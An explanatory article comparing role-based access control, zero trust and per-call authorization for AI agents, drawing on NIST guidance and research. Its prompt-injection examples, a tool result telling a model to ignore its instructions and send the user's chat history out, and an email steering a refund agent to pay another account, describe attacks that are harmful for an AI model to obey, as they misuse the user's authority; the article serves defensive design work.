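# Action-level authorization for AI agents compared with role-based access control and zero trust

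## What do roles, attributes and policies decide?

Action-level authorization is a method of access control in which software decides, just before an AI agent acts, whether to allow that specific action. The decision depends on the details of the action, such as the amount of a payment or the recipient of an email, and on the conditions at the time. Many organizations already use the older methods of role-based access control (RBAC), which attaches permissions to job roles, and zero trust, a security design in which being on the company network is not enough to be trusted. All three methods deal with who may do what to which data, and they share a vocabulary that is decades older than AI agents.

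### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as one that searches a mailbox or issues a refund. The model outputs a tool call, which names the function and fills in its arguments, such as order 1182 and $40 for a refund. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes one of the most common designs as a repeating loop of thought, action and observation.

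Nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, because each step depends on the result of the last. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and deliver it to a particular recipient. The assistant can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. In a conventional system, programmers fix such paths in the code, but an agent works out its path while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has read along the way.

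That mixing makes prompt injection possible, where text that an agent reads leads it to take actions its user did not ask for. Del Rosario and colleagues call this the indirect form; in the direct form, a malicious user types the instruction. The text may be in a web page, a PDF, an email or another program's response. In their example, a tool returns a passage with instructions to ignore the model's previous instructions and send the user's entire chat history to an outside site. An agent built on the simple loop may treat the passage as a valid new instruction and carry it out, using whatever access the user has given it.

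### Authentication and authorization

Authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, does not stop this attack. The agent is the one the organization installed, it runs for the user who started it, and its credentials are genuine. Only authorization, which decides whether the request may go ahead, could stop the transfer of the chat history.

The word "authorization" has shifted in meaning. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authorizing as granting a principal, meaning any entity that can hold such grants, access to certain information. An administrator does this in advance. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the word for the decision to permit or deny access,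 which a machine can make afresh at every request. Action-level authorization uses the word in this second sense. Having a tool available is not authorization in either sense because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, what an agent can invoke is separate from what it is allowed to invoke.

In its basic form, an authorization decision determines whether a subject may perform an operation on an object. The subject is the person or thing making the request. Hu and colleagues say the term usually means a human, but they also include a "non-person entity", such as an autonomous service, acting on behalf of a person or organization. An object is anything that needs protection, from a file to a device or a network. Operations include reading, editing, deleting and executing. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline whose staff work with the same reservations but have different permissions.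 A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight.

Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper recur throughout the later literature. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, which requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also gives designers a reason to distrust saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since someone may have withdrawn the authority in the meantime.

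A refund agent that can also read the payroll violates least privilege. If its refund calls go through a check but it also has a command line that reaches the payment database directly, it violates complete mediation. Zhou and Zhang add a difficulty with least privilege that did not arise in the 1975 paper. An agent can choose among several plans for the same task, and the plans need different privileges, so the task alone does not determine the minimum.

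### Role-based access control

Multi-user systems had used roles since the 1970s, but Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, gave them a general formal description. They argued that discretionary access control, in which a user who has access to a file can pass that access on to others, suits many organizations badly because data in a bank or hospital belongs to the organization rather than its employees. A doctor may prescribe medicine, for example, but should not be able to pass that permission on to a nurse. Under role-based access control, an administrator follows the organization's policy in deciding which roles exist, what each role may do and who belongs to it.

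In the 1992 model a role is a set of transactions, and a transaction is a procedure together with the data it touches. "Read" is not a transaction, but "read the savings file" is. The model uses three functions. For a subject *s*, AR(*s*) is the role the subject is using now and RA(*s*) is the set of roles the subject may take on. For a role *r*, TA(*r*) is the set of transactions open to that role. The statement exec(*s*, *t*) is true when subject *s* can execute transaction *t* at the current time. Three rules follow:

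- Role assignment: exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ AR(*s*) ≠ ∅. A subject without an active role can execute nothing.
- Role authorization: AR(*s*) ⊆ RA(*s*). A subject can use only a role that the organization allows it.
- Transaction authorization: exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ *t* ∈ TA(AR(*s*)). A subject can execute a transaction only if the active role includes it.

Under the third rule, membership in the right role is necessary for a transaction but not sufficient. Ferraiolo and Kuhn note that this leaves room for further restrictions, and give the example of a trainee who holds the role of supervisor but may carry out only some of a supervisor's transactions. RBAC therefore allowed extra conditions from the beginning, although the model did not specify what they might be.

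Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, restated the idea in the form that most later work uses. There are users *U*, roles *R*, permissions *P* and sessions *S*. Two relations connect them. User assignment, UA ⊆ *U* × *R*, records who belongs to which role, and permission assignment, PA ⊆ *P* × *R*, records which permissions each role carries. Both are many-to-many. A session belongs to exactly one user, who activates some or all of his or her roles in it. The permissions of a session *s* are the union of those carried by its active roles:

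perms(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA }, taken over every role *r* active in *s*.

Suppose an employee has two roles, Support and Billing. Support allows reading orders and creating refunds, and Billing allows changing bank details. In a session with only Support active, a request to change bank details fails, even though the employee could activate Billing. Sandhu and colleagues say this supports least privilege, because users can leave a powerful role inactive until a task requires it. In their base model, the user alone decides which roles to activate. When an agent acts on the employee's behalf, whoever sets up its session has to make that decision, and activating every role gives the agent all of the employee's permissions.

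Sandhu and colleagues describe a user as a human being but add that the concept can extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". Their model therefore doesn't prevent an organization from giving a role to an AI agent.

### Permissions are already about actions

RBAC's formal definitions cover actions as well as resources, which contradicts the common summary that RBAC controls resources while action-level authorization controls actions. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the set of permissions as 2^(OPS × OBS), where OPS is the set of operations and OBS is the set of objects. Each permission is therefore a set of pairs, each joining an operation to an object. A US national standard for RBAC followed in 2004.

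The earlier papers also describe permissions for specific actions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a bank teller who records savings deposits and an accounting supervisor who corrects them. Both need the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different procedures and write different values to the log, so a control that checked only file access could not tell them apart. Sandhu and colleagues say it should be possible to let a role credit an account without letting it debit the account. An organization that lets its agent call the tool for drafting an email but not the tool for sending one is using ordinary RBAC.

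Plain RBAC leaves out a call's arguments, the task behind it and current conditions. Permission to create refunds covers a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund alike, because the amount is an argument of the call and the permission specifies only an operation and an object (create, refund). The permission is also the same whether the agent is responding to a customer's complaint or following an instruction to pay in an incoming email. It doesn't change with the hour or when there is an open fraud alert on the account.

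Designers can work around some of this. A transaction in the 1992 sense includes a program, which can contain a limit, so a bank could define "refund up to $100" and "refund up to $1,000" as two transactions and give them to different roles. The limit is then in application code, and every new threshold requires another transaction. Stoller and a co-author at Stony Brook University extend the model itself by defining a parameterized RBAC, in which attributes of users and permissions act as implicit parameters of roles, so the missing values are a limit of plain RBAC rather than of every form of RBAC.

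Sandhu and colleagues place control over sequences of operations, such as the steps that turn a purchase requisition into a purchase order, outside RBAC and suggest building it on top. Roles only partly enforce the related principle of separation of duty, which keeps one person from completing a sensitive process alone. Ferraiolo and Kuhn imagine a policy under which the same employee may both initiate and authorize payments, but never authorize a payment that he or she initiated. They note that enforcing this requires checking the user's identity as well as the role. The 2001 proposal handles the dynamic version of the principle by limiting which roles a user can have active at the same time. That stops a cashier from acting as cashier and supervisor at once, but by itself it does not stop someone from initiating a payment in one role, dropping that role and approving the same payment in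 another.

### Role explosion

A company can also build conditions into the roles themselves, but this can require many more roles. Suppose employees should see a record only if it belongs to their department, comes from their region and is no more sensitive than their clearance allows. With 5 departments, 4 regions and 3 sensitivity levels, there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, and the company may need as many as 60 roles.

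Twelve roles, one for each value, would grant too much access. A session combines the permissions of all its roles, so an employee with the roles Finance and Germany would see finance records from every country and German records from every department, when the company meant to allow only German finance records. Role hierarchies, in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones, let administrators enter a shared permission once, but the combined roles are still needed. If access also depends on whether it is office hours, 60 roles can become 120.

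Hu and colleagues call this growth "role explosion", the established term, and describe the resulting roles as ad hoc, with few members. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil write in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (2010) that role explosion can produce thousands of roles in a large organization. In the worst case, *n* yes-or-no conditions require 2ⁿ roles, so ten conditions require 1,024.

### Attribute-based access control

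The company in the example has 60 combinations but only three attributes: department, region and sensitivity. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses the attributes directly, so it needs only one rule. An employee may view a record if the departments and regions match and the employee's clearance is at least as high as the record's sensitivity.

Hu and colleagues define ABAC as a method that grants or denies a subject's request based on the attributes assigned to the subject and the object, environment conditions, and policies written in terms of those attributes and conditions. Environment conditions, such as the time or the current threat level, do not depend on the subject or object. In their hospital example, a policy lets every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. When a new nurse practitioner arrives, the hospital records her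 job and department, and the policy covers her. The policy's author does not need to know about her in advance, and neither the policy nor the medical records have to change. If she moves to another department, her next request to view those records fails.

Hu and colleagues regard RBAC as in some ways a special case of ABAC that uses the single attribute "role". ABAC can still be complex. Kuhn and colleagues observe that *n* yes-or-no attributes give 2ⁿ possible combinations for rules, just as they do for roles. The company in the example needs fewer rules than roles because its policy is regular, so the condition "the departments match" covers all five departments. If each of the 60 combinations needed its own treatment, the company would need about 60 rules instead of 60 roles.

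It is less clear where the arguments of a tool call belong. The NIST guide's definition gives operations no attributes. The guide treats an operation as one of a fixed set of values, such as read or delete, and a refund of $4,000 does not fit neatly into such a set. A policy author can instead treat the proposed refund as an object with an amount attribute. Some frameworks do allow attributes of the action, including XACML, a policy language that the guide cites as consistent with ABAC. ABAC can therefore take account of argument values, but only if somebody has decided to represent them and the system supplies them with each request.

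### Decision points and enforcement points

Hu and colleagues divide the work of applying rules between two main components. The enforcement point intercepts the request and carries out the decision. The decision point makes that decision with a policy engine, which is software that evaluates written rules against a request and returns an answer. A policy information point supplies the attributes that the rules mention, and people use a policy administration point to write, test and store the rules.

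The refund agent's model might output a call for a refund of $400 on order 1182. The enforcement point holds the call and sends the decision point a description of it, including the agent, the employee it works for, the operation, the order and the amount. The decision point gets the employee's role and the state of the order from the information point. Without any involvement from the language model, it finds a rule that caps refunds by support staff at $100 and returns a denial, so the enforcement point does not run the function.

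The decision point and the enforcement point can run on different machines. An enterprise can run one central decision service for many enforcement points, or let each department run its own decision point with rules from a common store. Communication between machines takes time, and Hu and colleagues describe fetching attributes in advance, or keeping copies of them, to avoid delaying a request. Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to distrust a similar shortcut. A decision based on an hour-old copy of an employee's role may approve a refund for someone who lost that role half an hour ago.

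### Why organizations keep roles

An attribute system can express any role policy, but organizations have good reasons to keep their roles. The main one, according to Kuhn and colleagues, is that roles make access easier to review, and an organization has to determine how much risk its employees' access creates. Under RBAC, an auditor who wants to know who can issue refunds looks up which roles carry that permission and who holds them. Under ABAC, the answer depends on every attribute the rules mention, and the auditor may have to execute a large set of rules in the order the system applies them to find a single user's permissions. Kuhn and colleagues say this can make it impossible to determine the risk exposure of a given position.

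Roles and attributes also require work at different times. Designing a role structure can take many months, but once the roles exist, handling hiring, transfers and departures becomes clerical work. Sandhu and colleagues note that assigning users to roles typically takes less technical skill than deciding what the roles should permit. Attribute rules are quick to set up but hard to analyze later.

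The 2001 proposal by Ferraiolo and colleagues made it a core requirement that administrators can list the members of a role and the roles of a user. Listing a role's permissions was only an advanced option, because many well-accepted RBAC systems did not provide it. An auditor of such a system can see who is in the Support role but cannot easily see what that role permits.

Kuhn and colleagues recommend combining roles with attributes. In their role-centric version, roles set the maximum permissions and attributes can only reduce them. If *P* is the set of permissions that the active roles carry and *Q* the set that the attribute rules allow, the user receives the intersection *P* ∩ *Q*. In their example, four of ten attributes rarely change (such as position or office location) and six change often (such as time of day). Using only roles, or only rules, could require as many as 1,024 of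 them. Using roles for the four stable attributes and rules for the other six requires at most 16 roles and 64 rules, and an auditor can still tell from the roles the most that any user could do. The 1992 model allows this because it made role membership necessary but not sufficient for access.

Del Rosario and colleagues suggest a similar layering for AI agents, in which a role determines which classes of action an agent may ever perform and a narrower control gives it only the tools for its current step. For example, an agent adding up a bill has the calculator but cannot reach the email tool, even if its role includes sending email.

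## What did zero trust change?

A rule about roles or attributes protects a resource only if something checks requests against it. On a traditional company network, the most important check was at the edge, where a firewall separated the internal network from the internet. An employee who logged in from inside could reach many files and applications. Zero trust grew out of the failures of that arrangement and moved the check from the edge toward each resource.

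### The perimeter and its failures

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes where the perimeter model fails. Once attackers get past the firewall, they can move unhindered from one machine to the next, which security engineers call lateral movement. The firewall also does little to protect employees who work from home or data that a company keeps with a cloud provider, since neither is behind it.

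Rose and colleagues use the term "implicit trust zone" for an area where everyone counts as trusted after passing a checkpoint, like an airport's boarding area after security. An enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its own position in the flow of traffic, so they recommend shrinking the zone by moving enforcement points closer to the resources. The distance matters a great deal for AI agents. If the last enforcement point is at the entrance to a refund application, everything an agent does inside the application happens within the trust zone.

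The idea behind zero trust is older than the term. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicized it as "de-perimeterization", which meant limiting trust based on network location and not relying on a single static defense around a large network. The US Defense Department worked on a plan called "black core" that focused on securing individual transactions. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

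### BeyondCorp

Google built one of the best-known early zero trust systems, which its engineers Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described in *BeyondCorp* (2014). The company kept an inventory of the computers it managed and gave each one an identifying certificate. A second database listed users and their groups and was updated when personnel records changed. A single sign-on system authenticated users. Employees in Google's buildings connected to an unprivileged network, which gave them little more access than the public internet.

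Google employees opened internal applications through an access proxy, a server that passes only approved requests on to the applications. For each request, an access control engine in the proxy checked the user, the user's groups, the device's certificate and the device's inventory record. Whether the employee was in the office no longer mattered much. Google could, for example, restrict its bug tracker to full-time engineers using engineering devices, and it could lower its trust in a device that fell behind on updates.

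Ward and Beyer added that the engine could apply different rules to different parts of one application, so that viewing a bug report might require less strict checks than updating it. Zero trust therefore already distinguished between actions in 2014.

### The seven tenets

The paper by Rose and colleagues is NIST's Special Publication 800-207, on which the agency has based its later zero trust guidance. It defines zero trust as a collection of concepts for making accurate, "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organization assumes attackers have already compromised. Seven tenets follow, here in shortened form:

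1. The organization treats all data sources and computing services as resources.
2. It secures all communication regardless of network location, so a request from the office must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. It grants access to individual resources per session, after evaluating its trust in the requester, and with the least privileges needed to complete the task.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. The policy uses the observable state of the identity, the application and the device, and may also use behavior and conditions in the environment.
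5. The organization monitors the integrity and security of all its assets and trusts none of them inherently.
6. It authenticates and authorizes strictly before allowing access, and keeps reevaluating trust while communication continues.
7. It collects as much information as possible about its assets, network and communications, and uses it to improve security.

Rose and colleagues describe the tenets as an ideal and acknowledge that an organization may not implement all of them in their purest form.

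### One employee's request

Zero trust architecture uses the decision points and enforcement points of attribute-based access control, but splits the decision point into a policy engine and a policy administrator. The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. The policy administrator carries out that decision by opening or closing the path between the requester and the resource, and issues any credentials the session needs. These components communicate over a control plane that is logically separate from the network used for the organization's ordinary work.

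Suppose a support employee wants to open the refund application on a company laptop. In one of the deployment models that Rose and colleagues describe, software on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine looks up the employee's account and attributes, the laptop's patch level and installed software, the application's requirements (such as a second login factor), and recent reports of threats.

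If the engine approves, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the application. It may do this by sending them a network address and a session key. The laptop and gateway then connect and exchange encrypted data. The connection ends when the employee finishes the work, or earlier if the session times out or the employee fails to reauthenticate.

An AI agent working through this employee's account on this laptop produces the same evidence, even when a prompt injection has led it to request a $4,000 refund. A policy engine that checks only the account and the laptop has no basis for denying the request.

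Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2020. They warned that an attacker who could interact with an AI or other software agent that manages network security might trick it into performing a task for the attacker. They offered no specific remedy. The same limit applies to stolen credentials, which they also discussed. Zero trust keeps an attacker with a valid account and a company device from moving on to other resources, but the attacker may still reach whatever that account is allowed to reach.

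### The trust algorithm

The policy engine reaches its decision through what Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource, and it grants access, or allows an action such as reading or writing, only if the request meets all of them. A score-based algorithm calculates a confidence level from several sources of evidence and compares it with a threshold. Rose and colleagues give no formula, but a weighted sum is a simple version:

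score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a value between 0 and 1 from one source of evidence, and each *w* is the weight the organization gives that source. Suppose identity has a weight of 0.5, device state 0.3 and location 0.2. An employee who logs in correctly on a healthy laptop from an unfamiliar place scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8. If reading order records requires a score above 0.7 and changing them requires one above 0.9, the employee can read the records but not change them. A criteria-based algorithm that required a familiar location would deny both actions.

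Algorithms also differ in whether they use history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request by itself, which is faster but may miss an attack that stays within the account's allowed role. A contextual algorithm also considers recent behavior, so the policy engine has to keep records on every user and application. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100, which may lead a contextual algorithm to send an alert. They prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them, but warn that constant requests to reauthenticate make a system hard to use.

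History helps with an agent that starts copying records in bulk, but less with a single fraudulent refund, which hardly changes the day's total. The score in the example above also doesn't include the amount of a refund, and neither do the checks in plain RBAC.

Zero trust kept roles but changed how they are used. Rose and colleagues advise granting privileges individually rather than simply because a subject appears to fit a role, but they also want access policies to reflect the organization's "defined mission roles". NIST's later work on implementation lists poorly defined and poorly tracked user roles among the obstacles to zero trust, because organizations need user roles to enforce detailed policies for particular applications.

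### Does zero trust stop at the session?

Parts of the 2020 text suggest that zero trust ends once a session opens, which would make any check on an agent's later actions new. In their abstract, Rose and colleagues describe authentication and authorization as functions performed before a session begins, and their third tenet grants access "on a per-session basis". They explain that trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently", not necessarily directly before the session or transaction. An organization could therefore follow the tenet and let an agent issue a refund based on an evaluation from earlier in the day.

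The same tenet also requires least privilege for the task, so a session for looking up an order should not include permission to issue refunds. To enforce this, a system needs information about the task. The five categories of input that Rose and colleagues list for the trust algorithm do not describe the task that led to the request. They are the access request, the database of subjects, the database of devices and other assets, the resource's requirements, and threat intelligence.

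Other parts of the text clearly cover what happens during a session. Under the tenet on dynamic policy, the rules on which actions to permit can vary with the sensitivity of the data. Under the sixth tenet, an organization may reauthorize users while they work, for example when they request a new resource, modify a resource or show unusual activity. Issuing a refund modifies an account, so an ordinary zero trust policy could require a new authorization decision before every refund.

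Rose and colleagues permit an authorization decision on every action but do not require one, so the claim that zero trust stops at the session is wrong about the doctrine. They leave the frequency of these decisions to each organization's policy, which has to balance security against availability, usability and cost. They do not discuss the values inside a request, such as the amount of a payment, but they do not rule out checking them.

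### What happens after the session opens

NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, part of the web edition of a later practice guide, describes in more detail how a session runs. A session opens in five steps, from the initial request to the established connection. After that, the enforcement point monitors the actions the user or program sends to the resource and forwards them to the decision point. The decision point gathers current information, such as the device's state or signs of unusual behavior, and can have the enforcement point hold back a particular action or end the session.

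According to NIST, the enforcement point would ideally wait for a decision on every request before passing it on, but the burden of judging each one in real time may be too great. In most cases the enforcement point would instead have a set of rules for allowed requests, and possibly policies on when to require further checks. This is an informed judgment, as NIST gives no figures for the burden or for how many organizations work this way.

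Preset rules can still stop an action. For example, an enforcement point can apply the rule "Refuse refunds above $100" without consulting anyone. With such rules, the organization gives up current information, much as it does when a decision point relies on stored copies of attributes.

Encryption is another obstacle because an enforcement point in the middle of an encrypted connection cannot read the messages. It therefore cannot distinguish a request to view an order from a request to refund it. A company may have every component of a zero trust architecture and still be unable to see which actions its agents take. NIST suggests placing the enforcement point next to the requester, where messages are not yet encrypted, or next to the resource, where it can decrypt them. The company can also have another system, such as the resource itself, monitor the activity.

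### The 19 example builds

*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), NIST's practice guide SP 1800-35, describes 19 example systems that NIST assembled in a laboratory with commercial products from 24 technology companies. The first three relied on existing identity systems to make access decisions and protected only resources on the organization's own premises. The next three also protected cloud resources. The other 13 also controlled the network, for example by putting resources on separate segments behind gateways, or by creating a path to a resource only after the decision to allow access.

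Borchert and colleagues write that zero trust aims to verify, for each request, the requester's identity and role, the health of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, and whether the request is warranted and fits the organization's business process. A $4,000 refund on a $40 order would fail that last test if some component could apply it.

Their list of fundamental capabilities is much narrower. It consists of authenticating and periodically reauthenticating the user, the user's device and the machine that hosts the resource, with authorization as part of each step. Checks on the health of the two machines are "highly desirable". Nothing on the list concerns the particular action requested. Two of the first builds, one using Okta and Ivanti products for access decisions and the other using Microsoft's, worked similarly. They granted access if the user and device passed authentication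 and the device was healthy, and repeated these checks during the session, but neither build verified the machine that hosted the resource.

The team also wrote 57 scenarios to demonstrate the builds, and several of them involve decisions within an open session:

- In step-up authentication, a user with an active session asks to perform an action that requires an additional check.
- With just-in-time access, the organization grants temporary privileges for one part of a business process and revokes them afterward.
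- In a scenario about sensitive data, someone who can normally read and write may only read when using a personal device or working remotely.

Step-up authentication and just-in-time access were out of scope for the first three builds and at least two of the next three. The team set out to demonstrate all the scenarios in the remaining 13, but this doesn't show that every build succeeded. In Borchert and colleagues' summary, none of the 57 scenarios depends on a value inside an operation, such as an amount or a recipient. The closest depend on the type of operation or the sensitivity of the data.

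These results are limited evidence about ordinary deployments. The team used only the connections between products that vendors already offered, so a company with engineers to build custom integrations could do more, while one with older or fewer products might do less. One build had no confidence scores because no participating company supplied a scoring product that worked with that build's policy engine.

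Borchert and colleagues also found that a zero trust system often has several decision points, each with its own policies, and that these decision points typically do not share information. One may have data showing that a device fails the company's security requirements, while another has data showing that the device's user has behaved suspiciously. An agent that reads a mailbox and then issues a refund could pass through both, and each would decide without the other's information.

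### NIST's questions about agents

In February 2026, NIST addressed AI agents directly in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity and authorization standards can apply to agents. Among other questions, NIST asks the public how zero trust principles apply to agent authorization and how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need.

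The third tenet is harder to follow with agents because, as Zhou and Zhang noted, different plans for the same task can need different privileges. Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action and convey the intent behind it. Proof of authority and a statement of intent would be new kinds of evidence, beyond the account and device information in the 2020 architecture. But if an agent has followed a hidden instruction, its statement of intent would be poor evidence unless the system could compare it with what the user asked for.

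If an agent gains access to a new tool or data source while it is working, it may combine pieces of information into an answer more sensitive than any of them separately. Booth and colleagues ask how an organization would judge how sensitive the combined answer is and whether the user may see it. They also ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage after it happens.

Booth and colleagues' proposed project would apply the 2020 zero trust guidance, OAuth (a standard for issuing access tokens) and Next Generation Access Control (an attribute-based standard). It also includes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets agents find and call external tools and relies on OAuth for authorization. The project would cover agents inside organizations, but not external agents from untrusted sources. Possible uses include office work, security and software development.

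If the project goes ahead, its main product will be a practice guide with laboratory examples, like the one from 2025. NIST accepted comments until April 2, 2026, and said it would use them to decide the project's scope and whether a demonstration was the best way to address the problem.

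## What changes when the decision concerns an action?

Action-level authorization requires a separate decision on each call before it runs, based on the call's arguments and current conditions. For an agent issuing refunds, this means a new decision for every refund that takes into account the amount and recipient. NIST's zero trust guidance allows these steps but doesn't require them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the tool call as its unit of analysis. It describes each call by seven things: the chain of people and programs whose authority the call uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of what the user delegated, the time and session, and evidence of where the request came from. Plain RBAC uses only the first three, and it reduces the chain to a role.

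Before the tool call, the model has only produced text. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents an authorization gateway for agents, describes the tool call as "the point at which text becomes action". *Before the Tool Call* (2026) argues that there is no standard way to authorize each action an agent takes at this point. Currently, whether an action is allowed depends on the model's training or on whatever input checks the application's programmers wrote.

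*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes the change as a move from access control to action control. It covers an agent's rights to access data, draw inferences, call tools and take actions. The description exaggerates the contrast, since RBAC permissions already specify operations, but distinguishing these rights is useful because an agent allowed to read a customer's order history may not be allowed to act on what it finds there.

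### Two refunds for $120

Suppose an AI support agent works for an employee whose Support role allows them to create refunds. A customer paid $120 by card for order 2075. In request A, the agent asks the refund tool to return $120 to that card. In request B, it asks the same tool to send the $120 to a bank account that appears in a customer's email. The identity, role, session and tool are the same in both requests.

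Plain RBAC allows both requests, because the permission (create, refund) specifies no destination.

Session-level zero trust also allows both, even if it repeats its checks before each refund, because the account and the laptop are the same.

An action-level rule might allow a refund only if the destination is the card that paid for the order and the amount is no more than the customer paid. The policy engine looks up the order in the payment records, allows request A and denies request B. It would deny request B whether it came from a hidden instruction, a dishonest customer or a mistake by the model, so it does not have to detect a prompt injection. A cap on the amount could not have separated the two requests, because their amounts are equal.

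| | RBAC | Session-level zero trust | Action-level authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of decision | An operation on an object, for holders of a role | Access to one resource from one account and device | One call with its arguments |
| Moment | At the request, using permissions that an administrator assigned earlier | When the session opens, and at any later recheck | Just before the call runs |
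| Inputs | Active roles, operation, object | Account, device, the resource's requirements, threat reports | These facts as needed, plus arguments, task and current records |
| How long a "yes" lasts | Until someone changes the role or its permissions | Until the session ends or the system revokes access | For that one call |
| Request A | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Request B | Allow | Allow | Deny |
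| Typical failure | A permitted operation with harmful arguments | A harmful action inside a valid session | A rule that omits a relevant fact or trusts a false one |

The rule works only if the card number comes from the payment records. If the agent reported which card was used for the order, an email could lead it to report a false one. The rule also denies some honest requests. A customer who has closed the original card needs the money sent elsewhere, so the company must write an exception or have a person approve such refunds.

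The company could solve this particular problem more simply by building a refund tool that has no destination argument and always pays the original card, and giving the Support role permission to use it. Request B would then be impossible to make, and plain RBAC would be enough. This works when an argument has only one correct value, but not for an email tool, because the agent has to write to different people.

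### When a decision goes out of date

Even an approval for a single call can go wrong, because time passes between the decision and its effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed in the meantime. In the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it changed, for example after someone rewrote a script that a user had approved. The advisories are evidence that such failures occur in real products, but they do not establish how often.

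Santos-Grueiro proposes moving the check to the last point at which the system can still prevent the effect. There the system must find at least one complete justification for that exact effect, with every part still current. Checking the parts separately is not enough. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again for that version but later withdraws the second approval. If the system checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version, the first approval satisfies one check and the withdrawn approval satisfies the other, even though no live approval covers the change to version 8.

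### Why agents make the gap matter

A human employee in the Support role could also make request B. Companies have tolerated this partly because a trained employee may well question a refund to an unfamiliar account, and because an employee who steals can be fired. An agent takes over the employee's permissions but may not have the same judgment, and nobody can fire or prosecute it.

An agent also chooses its own steps, which weakens any consent the user gives at the start. According to Surapani and colleagues, approving a broad tool or account before work begins is a weaker form of consent than people give to ordinary apps, because nobody yet knows which calls the agent will make.

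Agents read text from strangers as they work, and some of it is useful. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source with the authority to make it. A trusted directory can supply the address of a recipient whom the user has already approved. But if a retrieved document contains an instruction to send a copy to someone else, following it would be a new disclosure, which the document has no authority to approve. In the refund example, the agent may use a customer's email to learn what was wrong with the order, but the email cannot authorize the company to pay a different account.

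Reviewing actions afterward is harder to rely on because an agent can make many calls before a person has read the log of the first. Surapani and colleagues point out that such logs help with audits but cannot prevent irreversible effects.

An agent often has all of its user's permissions, including many that the current request does not need. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, explain that an organization may have good reasons to let an agent read, export, create and delete records, because different tasks require different operations. If a user asks only for a summary of recent records, the agent still has permission to export them all. Checking the agent's credential shows that it may use the export tool, but not that the user's request calls for an export.

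### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Security engineers call permissions "ambient authority" when a program can use them because of where or for whom it runs, without specifying which permission an action relies on. The refund agent has ambient authority over refunds, so any refund call it makes during the session succeeds, regardless of who prompted it.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes a failure of this kind about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using a compiler could name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing information.

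The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when Tymshare later gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, with no way to specify which one it was using. It should have used the user's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's only for the statistics. A program in this position is called a confused deputy.

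The refund agent is a confused deputy if it makes request B, because it uses the company's authority to pay an account chosen by someone who lacks that authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorization. They argue that an attack's severity depends on the authority available to the agent at that moment, not on how sophisticated the text is. Agents are also easier to misuse than the compiler was, because an attacker using prompt injection may be able to choose both the operation and its target, whereas the user at Tymshare could choose only which file the compiler overwrote.

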